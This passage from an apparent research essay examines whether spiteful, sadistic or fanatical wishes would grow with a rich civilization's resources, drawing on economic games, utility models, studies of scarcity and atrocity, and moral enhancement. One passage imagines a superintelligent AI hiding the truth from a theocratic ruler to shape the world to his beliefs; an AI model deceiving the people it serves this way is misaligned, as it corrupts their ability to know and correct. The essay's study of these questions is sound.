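Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, thought that earlier games had exaggerated spite by leaving out the option to be kind. They let 346 people spend up to ten points to change a partner's score, with each point either adding three or taking three away. The players believed the partner was a person, but it was a computer program. Overall they leaned towards generosity, although less so if they had just learned that previous players had been spiteful. Based on earlier experiments, Watson and colleagues had predicted that 10–40% of players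 would be spiteful, and they concluded that their results contrast with the high rates in the literature. A very rich person would also have many options besides harm, so this design is closer to the situation that matters here than a game in which players can affect others only by harming them.

Players might also destroy money because they think the experimenter wants them to. A study of 480 people in rural Namibia (Vorlaufer 2019, described by Jeon and Mago) is evidence against this explanation. When players had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, 15.8% destroyed money, compared with 29.8% when only the experimenter could link them to their choices and 19.4% when nobody could. If players had been trying to please the experimenter, the rate should have been highest when they reported their choice in person.

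Karakostas and colleagues found that players destroyed far more when an authority explicitly urged them to, though this result comes from a single study.

Neither publication bias nor the artificial setting of the laboratory seems to have inflated the overall rate of destruction. Watson and colleagues raised the possibility that journals prefer shocking results, but Karakostas and colleagues found that in the game Abbink and Sadrieh invented, people destroyed money in 42% of decisions in unpublished studies and 30% in published ones. People also destroyed more in field experiments than in laboratory ones. The rate may still be inflated, though, because most of the pooled games gave players no way to be kind.

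### Victims whom people dislike

People are more willing to harm some strangers than others. Simunovic and colleagues found no extra hostility towards the other group when they put players into arbitrary groups, but real divisions do have an effect. In an experiment in eastern Slovakia, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that adolescents were more than twice as likely to copy a destructive peer when the victim was Roma as when the victim belonged to their own ethnic group. The discrimination almost disappeared when their peers behaved peacefully. Chowdhury and colleagues found that both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more once they knew a stranger's politics.

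Some players see themselves as punishing wrongdoers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Takahashi and Tanaka let people in Japan pay to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open against the government's request. Many did so, but they stopped treating these shops more harshly when they learned, for example, that a shop was following safety rules or faced bankruptcy. Such excuses would presumably not sway a retributivist who thinks the guilt is beyond excuse.

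### How far spiteful people go

Jeon and Mago write down a formula that separates the possible motives. In simplified form, a player's satisfaction is:

own money + standing relative to the other player + a × (1 if he destroys, 0 if not) + b × (amount he destroys) + retaliation

The number a measures the thrill of the act itself, which is the same however much the victim loses. The number b measures satisfaction that grows with the damage. The distinction matters for surplus resources because a person with a high a and a b of zero would be content with many small acts of destruction, while a person with a positive b wants the damage to be large.

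The best evidence about b comes from *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012), in which 48 people each bid in 16 auctions. Everyone made an opening bid, learned the highest opening bid, and then made a final bid no lower than their first. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. A player who didn't want to win could still raise his bid to just below the highest opening bid, which could force the winner to pay more. This cost him nothing and carried no risk of winning by accident.

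Suppose the highest opening bid is 100 and a player has bid 60. By raising his bid to 99 he can add up to 39 to the price. Kimbrough and Reiss measured spite as the fraction of the possible increase that a player chose:

spite = (final bid − opening bid) / (highest opening bid − 1 − opening bid)

A final bid of 60 scores 0, a bid of 80 scores about 0.5, and a bid of 99 scores 1. Nearly 70% of the scores were at the two extremes. Of 45 players, five did the maximum harm every time they could and six never did any. The amount of money the victim stood to lose made no detectable difference. Players became more spiteful as the session went on.

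Someone who only enjoyed interfering would have been as happy to bid 61 as 99, so the popularity of the maximum suggests that b is above zero for many people. But harm cost bidders nothing in these auctions, so someone with a faint wish for more of it would behave like someone with a strong one. Some bidders may also have seen the auction as a contest with the winner. Karakostas and colleagues left such auctions out of their analysis because people often overbid through misjudgement, but misjudgement is less of a problem here because players knew which bids would lose.

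Abbink and Sadrieh's students showed more restraint. In the hidden version, they destroyed something in 39.4% of decisions, and 20.4% of the maximum overall. When they destroyed anything, they destroyed about half of what they could on average, although destroying more was free. They may have been ashamed to destroy more, or they may have avoided very large losses because those would have shown that chance was not solely responsible.

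### From spite to sadism

None of these games shows that players enjoyed the destruction. Players destroyed more when they could do it secretly, but secrecy did not make the victim's loss more painful, so it probably increased destruction by reducing shame and the fear of retaliation.

The games also give a sadist little to enjoy. The victim is out of sight and loses only pocket money, and in the hidden versions he may not know that anyone has harmed him. *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether the other person is really suffering, and don't just enjoy aggression or the appearance of pain. If that is right, they might pay little to burn a stranger's money but much more to watch him suffer. Many people who would burn a stranger's money would also refuse to hurt him physically. The share of players who destroy money is therefore a bad estimate of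 the share of people who are sadists.

Jeon and Mago report that Raihani and Deutchman (2017) linked dark traits to more destruction, but that the results for personality as a whole are mixed. Destructive players are not always selfish in other ways. In Prediger and colleagues' (2014) field experiment in Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed money also contributed more than the median to a common fund.

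*What is malevolence?* also mentions Baumeister and Campbell's (1999) suggestion that sadistic behaviour might be addictive. An addicted sadist would want to inflict more cruelty the more he had already inflicted, which would make it much more worrying for him to have surplus resources. Apparently nobody has directly studied whether sadistic behaviour is addictive.

### Does destruction fall as it costs more?

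The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which the amount bought falls when the price rises by 1%. If it is below one, people buy less as the price rises but spend more in total.

In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, players burned about as much when it cost 10p per pound as when it cost 2p. At 25p, they burned about 44% less than the average at the lower prices. They still spent more on burning in total, because the higher price outweighed the drop in the amount burned. At this highest price, players gave up an average of about 15% of their own earnings, or roughly a pound. The share of players who burned anything did not depend on the price.

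Fear may explain some of this insensitivity, since a player who expects to lose his money anyway has little reason to save it. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo addressed this by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided. A player whose decisions took effect therefore couldn't lose money to anyone else's. Almost half of the players still burned money, and the elasticity was below one up to a price of about 22p. But Jeon and Mago report that people burn less, and are more sensitive to the cost, when they have no reason to fear that others will burn their money.

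Karakostas and colleagues compared free and costly destruction across all the money-burning and similar games. Charging players for destruction made it about six percentage points less frequent but had no clear effect on the average amount destroyed. The games differed too much for them to estimate how the effect varied with the price.

In nearly all of these experiments, destroyers lost less than their victims. Jeon and Mago found only one game in which destruction cost the destroyer as much as it cost each victim. The evidence therefore covers people who can do several pounds' worth of damage for one pound, and they might not pay ten pounds to do one pound's worth.

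### Larger sums

Most of these games are played for about the price of a snack or a meal. Masclet and Rebière (2023), whom Jeon and Mago cite, compared games for real money with games for imaginary money. People destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but they responded to prices and inequality in the same way. This is reassuring about the method, although the comparison only covers small amounts of real money.

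Economists have studied larger sums mainly in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A player who rejects 20% of £10 gives up £2 to deprive the other of £8, and with £1,000 at stake the same rejection means giving up £200 to deprive the other of £800. If people rejected the same percentages at both stakes, the amount they were willing to lose to deprive the other player would therefore grow in proportion to the sum. Zizzo and Oswald cite experiments by Hoffman and colleagues (1996) and by Cameron (1999) in which people behaved in broadly the same way with large sums as with small ones. They also mention a high-stakes experiment in which players still regularly rejected offers below 30% in the final round.

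However, a player who rejects a low offer is responding to an insult, and may be defending fairness. Kimbrough and Reiss note that researchers disagree about the motive. Ultimatum game experiments show that anger can persist when the stakes rise, but this anger is different from a stranger's wish to do harm without provocation.

High-stakes experiments are also limited because they test whether spite is stronger than need. A labourer who gives up several months' wages to hurt someone gives up food, rent or his children's schooling. People in a very rich civilization would already have met their needs, so spending on harm would barely reduce their comfort. In this respect, the owner of a galaxy is more like a student with a spare pound than like the labourer. Even if experiments showed that people stop being spiteful when it costs them months of wages, they could become spiteful again once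 they were rich enough not to notice the expense.

Someone with a surplus would also have to choose between cruelty and other uses for it, and hardly any of the games offer such a choice. Watson and colleagues came closest by offering kindness and cruelty at the same price, and their players tended to choose kindness. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that players who had earned more points earlier in the game were less generous, but the whole bonus was worth at most 60 cents.

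The experiments are also too small to reveal the people who matter most. If one person in a thousand would spend a fortune on cruelty, a study with 100 participants would probably include none of them. A study with 10,000 would include about ten, but they would look the same as everyone else who pressed the button.

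## Would spiteful and sadistic wishes keep growing as resources grow?

A student who burns a stranger's pound might burn a million pounds if he could, or he might lose interest after ten. Economists describe such differences with utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. The shape of a cruel person's utility function determines whether he would want a galaxy's resources.

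### Paying for other people's losses

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumed that people care about other players' money as well as their own. With two players, the simplest version is:

utility = own money + a × other player's money

The number a lies between −1 and 1. It is positive for altruists, zero for selfish people and negative for spiteful ones. Someone with a = −0.2 would pay up to 20 cents to make the other player lose a dollar.

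Levine estimated a mainly from ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries, usually for about $10. The simple version did not fit. Players turned down low offers as often as quite spiteful people would, but the offers they made were too generous for people that spiteful. Levine therefore let the weight depend on what a player believes about the other player's character:

weight = (a + λ × other player's a) / (1 + λ)

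With λ at 0.45, he could fit the results with three groups: 20% of people at −0.9, 52% at −0.22 and 28% at 0.29. By this formula, someone in the middle group would pay up to 43 cents to cost a very spiteful person a dollar, but only 6 cents to cost an altruist a dollar.

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, finds these estimates implausible. He calculates that they imply 72% of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would give up more than 95 cents, which ought to lead to massive vandalism. Levine's formula gives lower amounts, about 22 and 69 cents for a stranger of average character, but the objection still holds. Rotemberg also cites experiments by Charness and Rabin in which 73% of people gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400, and almost nobody made a significant sacrifice to hurt anyone.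 He thinks most people are mildly kind until someone seems too selfish, and then they get angry and enjoy harming that person.

Levine warns that his linear function would be unsuitable for large stakes. One reason is that a dollar means less to a rich man than to a poor one. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, and a spiteful man gives his neighbour's satisfaction a weight of −0.2. If they are equally rich, he will pay up to 20 cents to make his neighbour a dollar poorer. If he is a thousand times richer, he will pay up to $200, even though he is no more spiteful.

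### When the victims have nothing left

Levine's function covers a fixed list of players, and they can lose only what they have. A simple way to write this kind of spite is:

value of harm = s × min(h, W)

Here, s is the strength of the wish, h is the loss the spiteful person tries to cause, and W is everything his victims have to lose, including their health and freedom from pain as well as their money. If each unit of harm costs him p, he will never spend more than pW on harming them. W rises if the victims get richer, but once they have nothing left to lose, more resources won't help him fulfill this wish.

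The most common forms of spite seem to have limited targets. Someone who wants revenge on fifty people, for example, will eventually have no one left to punish. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton say in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a general wish to harm people severely and unconditionally is rare in humans. A wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere, and a wish to inflict large harms on members of other groups is also fairly widespread.

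He could still want them to suffer for a very long time. Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners. He might also want to punish digital copies of his enemies, if he thought the copies shared their guilt. The limit therefore holds only if he never adds new victims to the list.

### Pleasure that fills up, and pleasure that does not

Sadists who want the pleasure of cruelty have a different limit. Each has one brain and limited waking hours, so there may be a maximum amount of enjoyment he can get, however many victims he has.

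A sadist may keep spending more on cruelty as his resources grow even if each victim adds less pleasure than the one before, because the same may be true of everything else he could buy. Suppose a man, like the woman who wanted monuments, gets satisfaction equal to 100 times the natural logarithm of x from spending x on comfort, and his only other wish is cruel. The table shows h, the amount he would spend on cruelty, for different budgets.

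| Cruel wish | Value to him | Budget 100 | Budget 1,000 | Budget 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin existing people | 1 per unit, up to 50 units | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pleasure with a maximum | 100 × (1 − e^(−h/10)) | 21 | 46 | 115 |
| Pleasure without a maximum | 25 × ln(h) | 20 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Each further victim | 1 per unit, without limit | 0 | 900 | 999,900 |

If his pleasure from cruelty grows logarithmically, he spends a fifth of any budget on it, because the value of extra comfort falls just as fast. He would stop at 25 units only if he also had a harmless linear wish, such as monuments worth 1 per unit. Spending at small budgets is also a poor guide to spending at large ones. With a budget of 100, the man whose pleasure has a maximum spends 21 units on cruelty, while the man who values every further victim spends nothing.

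The pleasure of hurting people might wear off with repetition, but it might also grow. Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, suggest that sadism follows an opponent-process model, in which the body counters a strong reaction with an opposite one that gets stronger each time. Someone who feels distress when he first hurts people may therefore later feel less distress and more of the pleasure that follows it.

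If sadism is addictive, demand for cruelty may keep growing even if the capacity for pleasure is limited. A man who needed 10% more cruelty every year would need almost 14,000 times as much after a century. But habits can level off, and Baumeister and Campbell's model doesn't imply any particular rate of growth.

Laboratory studies don't settle whether these wishes keep growing with resources. *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that among sadistic people who chose to kill bugs, those who killed more seemed to enjoy it more, though perhaps they killed more because they enjoyed it more. Medical Xpress (2018) describes research in which sadistic people enjoyed causing harm but were in a worse mood afterwards, which could put them off or make them want to do it again.

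### Creating victims

Some people might value the suffering itself, whether or not they feel anything when it happens. If N is the number of victims and v is the value of each one's suffering to the cruel person, then:

value of harm = v × N

This function is linear, but today N can't be larger than the number of people and animals within reach. Someone who could create digital minds that suffer would have no such limit and could turn any amount of energy and matter into more victims.

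Even Levine's function becomes unlimited if it includes people who don't exist yet. A new person in misery has a negative payoff, and a negative payoff multiplied by a negative weight is positive. A spiteful person with this function would therefore gain from creating miserable people, though not from creating happy ones.

A sadist who wanted unlimited suffering would have to care about victims he would never see, since nobody could watch a trillion people suffer. *What is malevolence?* reports that sadists may care whether suffering is real. Even so, they may not want a second victim as much as the first, let alone a trillionth.

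### Keeping ahead of a rival

Rotemberg also discusses a function by Fehr and Schmidt in which people compare themselves with others:

utility = own wealth − α × (rival's lead, if he is ahead) − β × (own lead, if the rival is behind)

If α is positive, a person dislikes having less than a rival. If β is zero, the comparison stops mattering once he has caught up, so matching a rival whose wealth isn't growing takes a fixed amount of wealth. If β is negative, he enjoys having more than his rival and always wants a bigger lead. Two people like this would compete until no unclaimed resources were left, even if neither had any use for what he collected.

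Such a contest may not hurt anyone if the rivals compete over monuments. It becomes cruel if they compete over how many people they can enslave, or if one finds it easier to ruin the other than to build more himself, since either would narrow the gap between them. Rivalry can therefore create unlimited demand for resources even if neither rival wants anyone to suffer. The amount of harm depends on what the rivals compete over and what they can destroy.

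### Small demand, large harm

A cruel wish can be satiable and still cause enormous suffering, because a mind needs very little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a digital mind used the same amount, running eight billion of them, about one for every person alive today, would take:

8 × 10⁹ × 20 watts = 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so these minds would need only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its output. One second of the Sun's total output, if stored, could run them for about 75 million years.

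Nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer, or how much energy they would need if they could. But even if each one used a million times as much energy as a human brain, eight billion of them would use less than a billionth of the Sun's output. This calculation leaves out the materials and cooling the computers would need, but those requirements would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

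A sadist who would be satisfied with eight billion victims therefore demands almost no resources by the standards of a rich civilization. He wouldn't need to conquer anyone or outbid them for a galaxy, and his spending would be hard to notice among everyone else's, so an inspector who looked only for people with huge holdings would miss him. How much someone demands is separate from how much harm he would do, since the collector who wants every galaxy for his monuments may never hurt anyone.

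It still matters whether cruel wishes have a limit. At 20 watts each, the Sun's entire power output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds, more than two quadrillion times the number of people alive today. Someone who valued every further victim would want to harm all of them, and then those that other stars could support. A limit on his wishes would rule out the worst outcomes, but it could still allow eight billion victims.

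### What cruel people with power have done

Research on soldiers and other violent people offers some evidence that a taste for cruelty can grow. In a survey reported in Scientific American's *Psychology of War Helps to Explain Atrocities*, about a third of the men said that once they were used to being cruel, they wanted to be "crueler and crueler". Former fighters quoted in *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* said violence frightened them at first but came to seem normal.

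In *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms*, a study of former child soldiers and other people in northern Uganda, the number of crimes someone had committed was the only significant predictor of how much they enjoyed aggression. That could mean that committing violence leads people to enjoy it, or that people who enjoy violence commit more of it.

Other findings suggest that an unlimited taste for cruelty is less common. Among 95 combatants in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, 48% said that making an opponent suffer had been exciting, but 23% reported becoming used to cruelty and fewer than 10% said they had harmed others just because they wanted to. Baumeister concludes in *Evil* that people rarely brutalise the innocent for sadistic pleasure, and that most perpetrators don't enjoy what they do, at least at first. All these people had limited power and were often in danger, so they are a weak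 guide to what a secure ruler would want.

There is even less evidence about rulers. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Glad (2002) examines several ancient tyrants as well as Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and asks why such men undermine themselves once they have power. She considers malignant narcissism, which combines narcissism with antisocial behaviour, paranoia and a sadism that the person does not regard as a fault. Rulers who keep going after it stops serving their interests may have a desire that is never satisfied, but it could be for power, admiration or safety rather than for others' suffering.

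The number of people a tyrant killed doesn't show how much he wanted others to suffer for its own sake. Stalin could have killed millions out of fear or ideology while taking pleasure in the fate of only a few men he knew. Speer said that Hitler repeatedly watched the film of the hanged conspirators. If true, Hitler may have kept getting pleasure from the same few victims. But this is a single anecdote, and it concerns revenge on people he hated.

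To tell the two kinds of appetite apart, a historian would need to know whether a ruler sought more cruelty for its own sake as his power grew, excluding what he did to stay in power. Even that would not show what he would do if he could bring new victims into existence, which no ruler has ever been able to do.

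## Would wealth, security and mental enhancement make people less cruel?

An unlimited appetite for cruelty endangers the future only if someone still has it when surplus resources become available. Poverty, fear and ignorance probably cause much of today's cruelty, and a very rich civilization could largely eliminate them. It might also be able to alter people's minds directly. Cruel and fanatical people could then become so rare that their share of resources would hardly matter.

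### Harsh societies and dark traits

*Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries and US states* (2025) is the largest study of this question. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues compared scores on D, the common core of the dark traits, for 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and another 144,576 people in the 50 US states. They combined corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide in 2000–2004 into an index for each country and state, then tested whether people in places where these conditions were worse scored higher on D about 20 years later.

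Corruption and inequality were linked to higher dark personality scores in both samples, but Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, reports that the effects were small. The link was stronger among younger people and in individualistic societies. The University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* gives Indonesia and Mexico as examples of countries with higher scores, and Denmark and New Zealand as examples of countries with lower ones.

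Using older social data helps rule out the possibility that today's selfish citizens caused the bad conditions. But corruption changes slowly, so an earlier generation of selfish people could have produced both the corruption and the selfish children. The participants were also volunteers who had found the test online, and the researchers didn't know how long they had lived in the places they reported.

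The same answer may also mean different things in different places. One statement on the questionnaire is "People who mess with me always regret it". In a town without reliable police, a peaceful shopkeeper has good reason to want people to believe that about him. A country with more careless answers could also look darker, because such answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale and most people score below the middle.

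Zettler thinks reforms that reduce corruption and inequality may also make future citizens less selfish. If reform lowered everyone's selfishness score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from 2.3% to 1.8% on a bell curve. Cutting the share from 2.3% to a hundredth of that would require lowering the average by about one and a half standard deviations. Even then, nearly two million people in a population of eight billion would remain above that threshold.

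### Herders on good and bad land

*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) came closer to isolating the effect of scarcity. It studied 120 herders in southern Namibia, half of them on land that yields 400–800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and half on land that yields less than 100. Each herder received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay one dollar to destroy five dollars belonging to an anonymous partner. On the poorer land 40% did so, compared with 23.3% on the better land.

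The difference is ten people. Prediger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, but from a one-sided test, which checks only for more spite on the poorer land. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as significant.

There is fairly good evidence that scarcity came before spite. The difference in plant growth comes from the soil, and newcomers need permission to settle, so spiteful people can't easily have moved to the worse land. All the herders belong to the same ethnic group, speak the same language and are Christian. Still, the experiment compares only two areas, and some unmeasured difference between them could explain the result.

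Fear of attack does not seem to explain the gap. Prediger and colleagues' percentages imply that about 15 people in each area expected their partner to destroy their money. Among the rest, about ten people on the poor land destroyed their partner's money, compared with three on the better land. Scarcity did not make people less cooperative either. In a second game, herders on the poor land contributed 47% of their money to a common fund, and those on the better land contributed 45%.

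The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the size of people's herds, so income alone did not explain it either. Perhaps years of competition for grass had made people more spiteful, in which case a sudden gift of money might not change them quickly. But everyone in the study was poor by world standards, so we can't learn much about billionaires from these results, which show what happens when poor people have a little more.

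Scarcity can also lead to murder. Prediger and colleagues cite research by Edward Miguel in rural Tanzania, where killings of elderly women accused of witchcraft rose significantly after droughts and floods. The killers were usually relatives, in poor households that had lost much of their income. Prosperity and the knowledge that witches don't exist would each remove much of the pressure behind such killings.

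### The end of judicial torture

Until the eighteenth century, courts in much of continental Europe routinely ordered torture to obtain confessions. Prussia restricted it in 1740 and gave it up in the 1750s, and France abolished it in the 1780s. Governments also abandoned punishments designed to cause agony, such as burning alive and *lingchi* (death by slicing), which China abolished in 1905. No rich democracy uses these punishments today.

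Prussia and France gave up judicial torture before industry had made most of their people richer, which doesn't fit the idea that wealth made people gentler. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), gives more credit to literacy and humanitarian ideas. The legal historian John Langbein, in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), points instead to a change in the rules of evidence. The old law required two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime, so courts without witnesses needed confessions. Once judges could convict on circumstantial evidence, they had much less use for torture. If Langbein is right, the abolition of torture is weak evidence that people had become kinder.

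Governments also brought torture back. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people during the Great Purge. Germany was one of the richest and best-educated countries in the world when the Nazis took power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the suffering in Nazi, Soviet, Maoist and Khmer Rouge camps often went beyond what interrogation or deterrence required, which suggests that some of it was punishment for its own sake.

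### Comfortable people who still do harm

Some psychologists think wealth makes people behave worse. In *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012), Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. In another of their studies, people who had been thinking of themselves as high in rank took more sweets from a jar set aside for children.

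Later work with larger or better samples points the other way. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) analysed large representative surveys and found that people of higher social class tended to give, volunteer and help more. James Andreoni and colleagues (2021) delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city, and richer households were more likely to return them. Neither set of studies measured cruelty. A driver who cuts in front of others, for example, wants to get home sooner and probably takes no pleasure in delaying them.

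Poverty does not explain political violence very well either. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with other Lebanese of similar age. About 28% of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33% of the wider population. About 47% of the fighters had attended secondary school, compared with 38%. Armed groups may turn away poor or uneducated volunteers, so poverty could still affect who wants to join. But these groups can evidently find plenty of recruits who are neither poor nor uneducated.

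A life without hardship might also be boring. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) reports nine studies of boredom and cruelty. People who were often bored reported more sadistic tendencies, as did bored soldiers, parents and internet trolls. In four experiments with 4,097 participants, the researchers made some people bored and gave them a chance to kill worms or destroy other participants' pay.

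The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of these experiments, in which 129 people watched either a boring 20-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Each person had three named maggots and a coffee grinder that, unknown to them, didn't harm the maggots. Twelve people watching the waterfall and one watching the documentary put at least one maggot through the grinder. If the two groups were about the same size, nearly a fifth of the bored group did it.

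When people had no alternative, boredom made even those low in sadism more destructive, but when they had several things to choose from, it increased cruelty only among those who were already highly sadistic. A rich civilization would offer almost endless entertainment, so most bored people would find something harmless to do. Highly sadistic people, who are the concern here, might not. However, watching a waterfall for 20 minutes is a poor model of the boredom someone might feel after owning a galaxy for a thousand years.

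Pfattheicher and several of the same colleagues found a similar link outside the laboratory in *I enjoy hurting my classmates*, which covered 1,038 pupils aged 10 to 18. Boredom and sadistic acts at school correlated at 0.36, but this may be because sadistic pupils find lessons duller than others do.

Wealth also can't end contests for rank. In Namibia, herders in the top third of their group by herd size destroyed less money than those in the bottom third, which Prediger and colleagues took as a sign that relative position matters. The difference was not significant when they counted only people who lived mainly from farming. But if relative position does matter, making everyone's herd a thousand times larger wouldn't help, because the same people would still be at the bottom.

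A very rich person might also find cruelty easier if he never had to do it himself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that the crew who bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. With powerful enough AI, carrying out a cruel wish might take no more effort than answering a survey. Distance would remove some of the horror that holds people back, though a sadist who wants to be present might enjoy it less.

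Genes put some limit on what better surroundings can do. Researchers estimate their influence by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary between people. In the simplest method:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.3, the heritability is 0.6, meaning genetic differences account for 60% of the variation. In a fairly small 2008 twin study, Philip Vernon and colleagues estimated the heritability of psychopathy at 64%, narcissism at 59% and Machiavellianism at 31%.

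Living conditions can still change a heritable trait. Height is about 80% heritable, yet better food and health have made people in many countries several centimetres taller on average over a century. Better conditions could similarly make everyone less callous, but some people would probably still be much more callous than others.

### Cleverer or kinder

A rich civilization might therefore try to change minds directly. To affect cruelty itself, it would have to change what people want, not only make them more intelligent. A more intelligent sadist would be better at finding victims and not getting caught. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled the research on intelligence and the dark triad in 2013 and found almost no relationship between them, so there is little reason to expect more intelligent people to be kinder by nature.

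Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this distinction central to *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). They argued that it is generally easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car can kill several people in a few seconds, but very few people ever get the chance to save as many. Science keeps increasing the number of people one person can kill, and more intelligent people would advance it faster. Our moral feelings evolved in small groups that had only simple weapons.

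Their worry gets worse as dangerous knowledge spreads. If n people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p of doing so, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000, the chance is about 10% for 10,000 people and above 99.99% for a million. Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity should look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They believed these traits have a biological basis that drugs or genetic changes might alter.

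The limited evidence from existing drugs is mixed. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) found that citalopram, an antidepressant, made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. A drug that weakens the urge to punish would help reduce retribution, but a population that took it might be easier to exploit. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2010) found that the hormone oxytocin made men more cooperative with their own group but not with a rival one. That effect would be undesirable in a fanatic, although other researchers have struggled to replicate several findings about oxytocin.

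One objection to moral enhancement is that the people who most need it would refuse it. A sadist who likes being one has no reason to take a pill that would stop him enjoying cruelty, and a fanatic would see the pill as an attempt to corrupt him. Persson and Savulescu accepted this point and suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water supply.

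Compulsory enhancement would reach only people whom the authorities could compel. A dictator would exempt himself, and might use the treatment to make his subjects more obedient. Voluntary enhancement could still help over several generations if most parents chose to have kinder children, because fewer people would then be likely to become cruel leaders or help them. But it would not stop a cruel ruler who already had power and could live for centuries.

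### Would fanatics change their minds?

A less intrusive hope is that people would give up cruel aims on their own if they knew more and had time to think. Some writers on AI have proposed building systems that serve the wishes people would have after such reflection, rather than their current ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version includes what people would want if they were more like the people they wished to be.

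*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to doubt that wealth, security and mental enhancement would make fanatics less cruel. Many fanatics care more about seeing their beliefs vindicated than about finding out whether those beliefs are true. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995, apparently acted in part to make biblical predictions come true. Someone who believes he has God's final word may regard any change of mind as heresy, and becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him more zealous.

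The essay imagines a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed and now controls a superintelligent AI. If he learned the truth, he would see that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him that knowledge and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

This example is less convincing than it looks, because the proposal was to serve the wishes the ruler would have once he knew the truth, and a ruler who already knew the truth would not need protection from it. The main difficulty is that he must agree to the process or someone must impose it on him, and he may well prefer an AI that obeys him as he is.

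Yudkowsky suggested that a terrorist group careful enough to build such an AI would also be humble enough to include the rest of humanity in the process. According to the essay, however, the group could steal the technology, and fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming wiser.

The best case for optimism is that many of the beliefs behind hatred are mistaken about matters of fact. The philosopher John Harris made this point against Persson and Savulescu in 2011, arguing that reason and education are the obvious remedies for prejudice. For example, people who kill a widow because they think she caused a drought are mistaken about its cause. Nazis falsely believed that Jews were conspiring to dominate the world, and many claimed to be acting in self-defence. If someone wants to punish people only for what he thinks they did, proof that they didn't do it should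 stop him.

The more certain he is, the longer the proof takes to work. Suppose he puts the odds that the accusation is true at 999 to 1, and then learns something 100 times as likely if the accused are innocent as if they are guilty. The odds fall to about 10 to 1, so he is still 91% sure. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength lowers his confidence to about 9%. But if he starts with a probability of exactly one, no amount of evidence will change his mind. The essay makes a similar point with a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi views but isn't absolutely certain of them, and so could still change his mind.

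Real people also have ways of avoiding evidence. In 1921 *The Times* showed that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the supposed minutes of a Jewish conspiracy, were a forgery. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that newspapers' complaints that the document was forged were the best proof that it was genuine. His hatred of Jews probably did not come from reading the *Protocols*, and people whose hatred comes first can replace each disproved accusation with another.

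Many people who are not fanatics also put other things ahead of evidence. The essay cites a survey in which 30% of Americans said they would stick with their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. In Pakistan, more than 90% said that religion is always right in such conflicts. Even so, the essay suggests that most people would probably come to value truth after enough reflection, and that some fanatics might accept a neutral process of learning if they expected it to prove them right.

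Better information is least likely to make people less cruel when they already have the facts right. A retributivist may know exactly what a murderer did and still want him to suffer forever. A sadist can know that his victim is innocent and in agony, and want him to suffer. Ideology lets some sadists hurt people while still thinking of themselves as good. Disproving the ideology would take away that excuse, which might stop the sadists who need one.

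## How does dangerous fanaticism differ from strong moral conviction?

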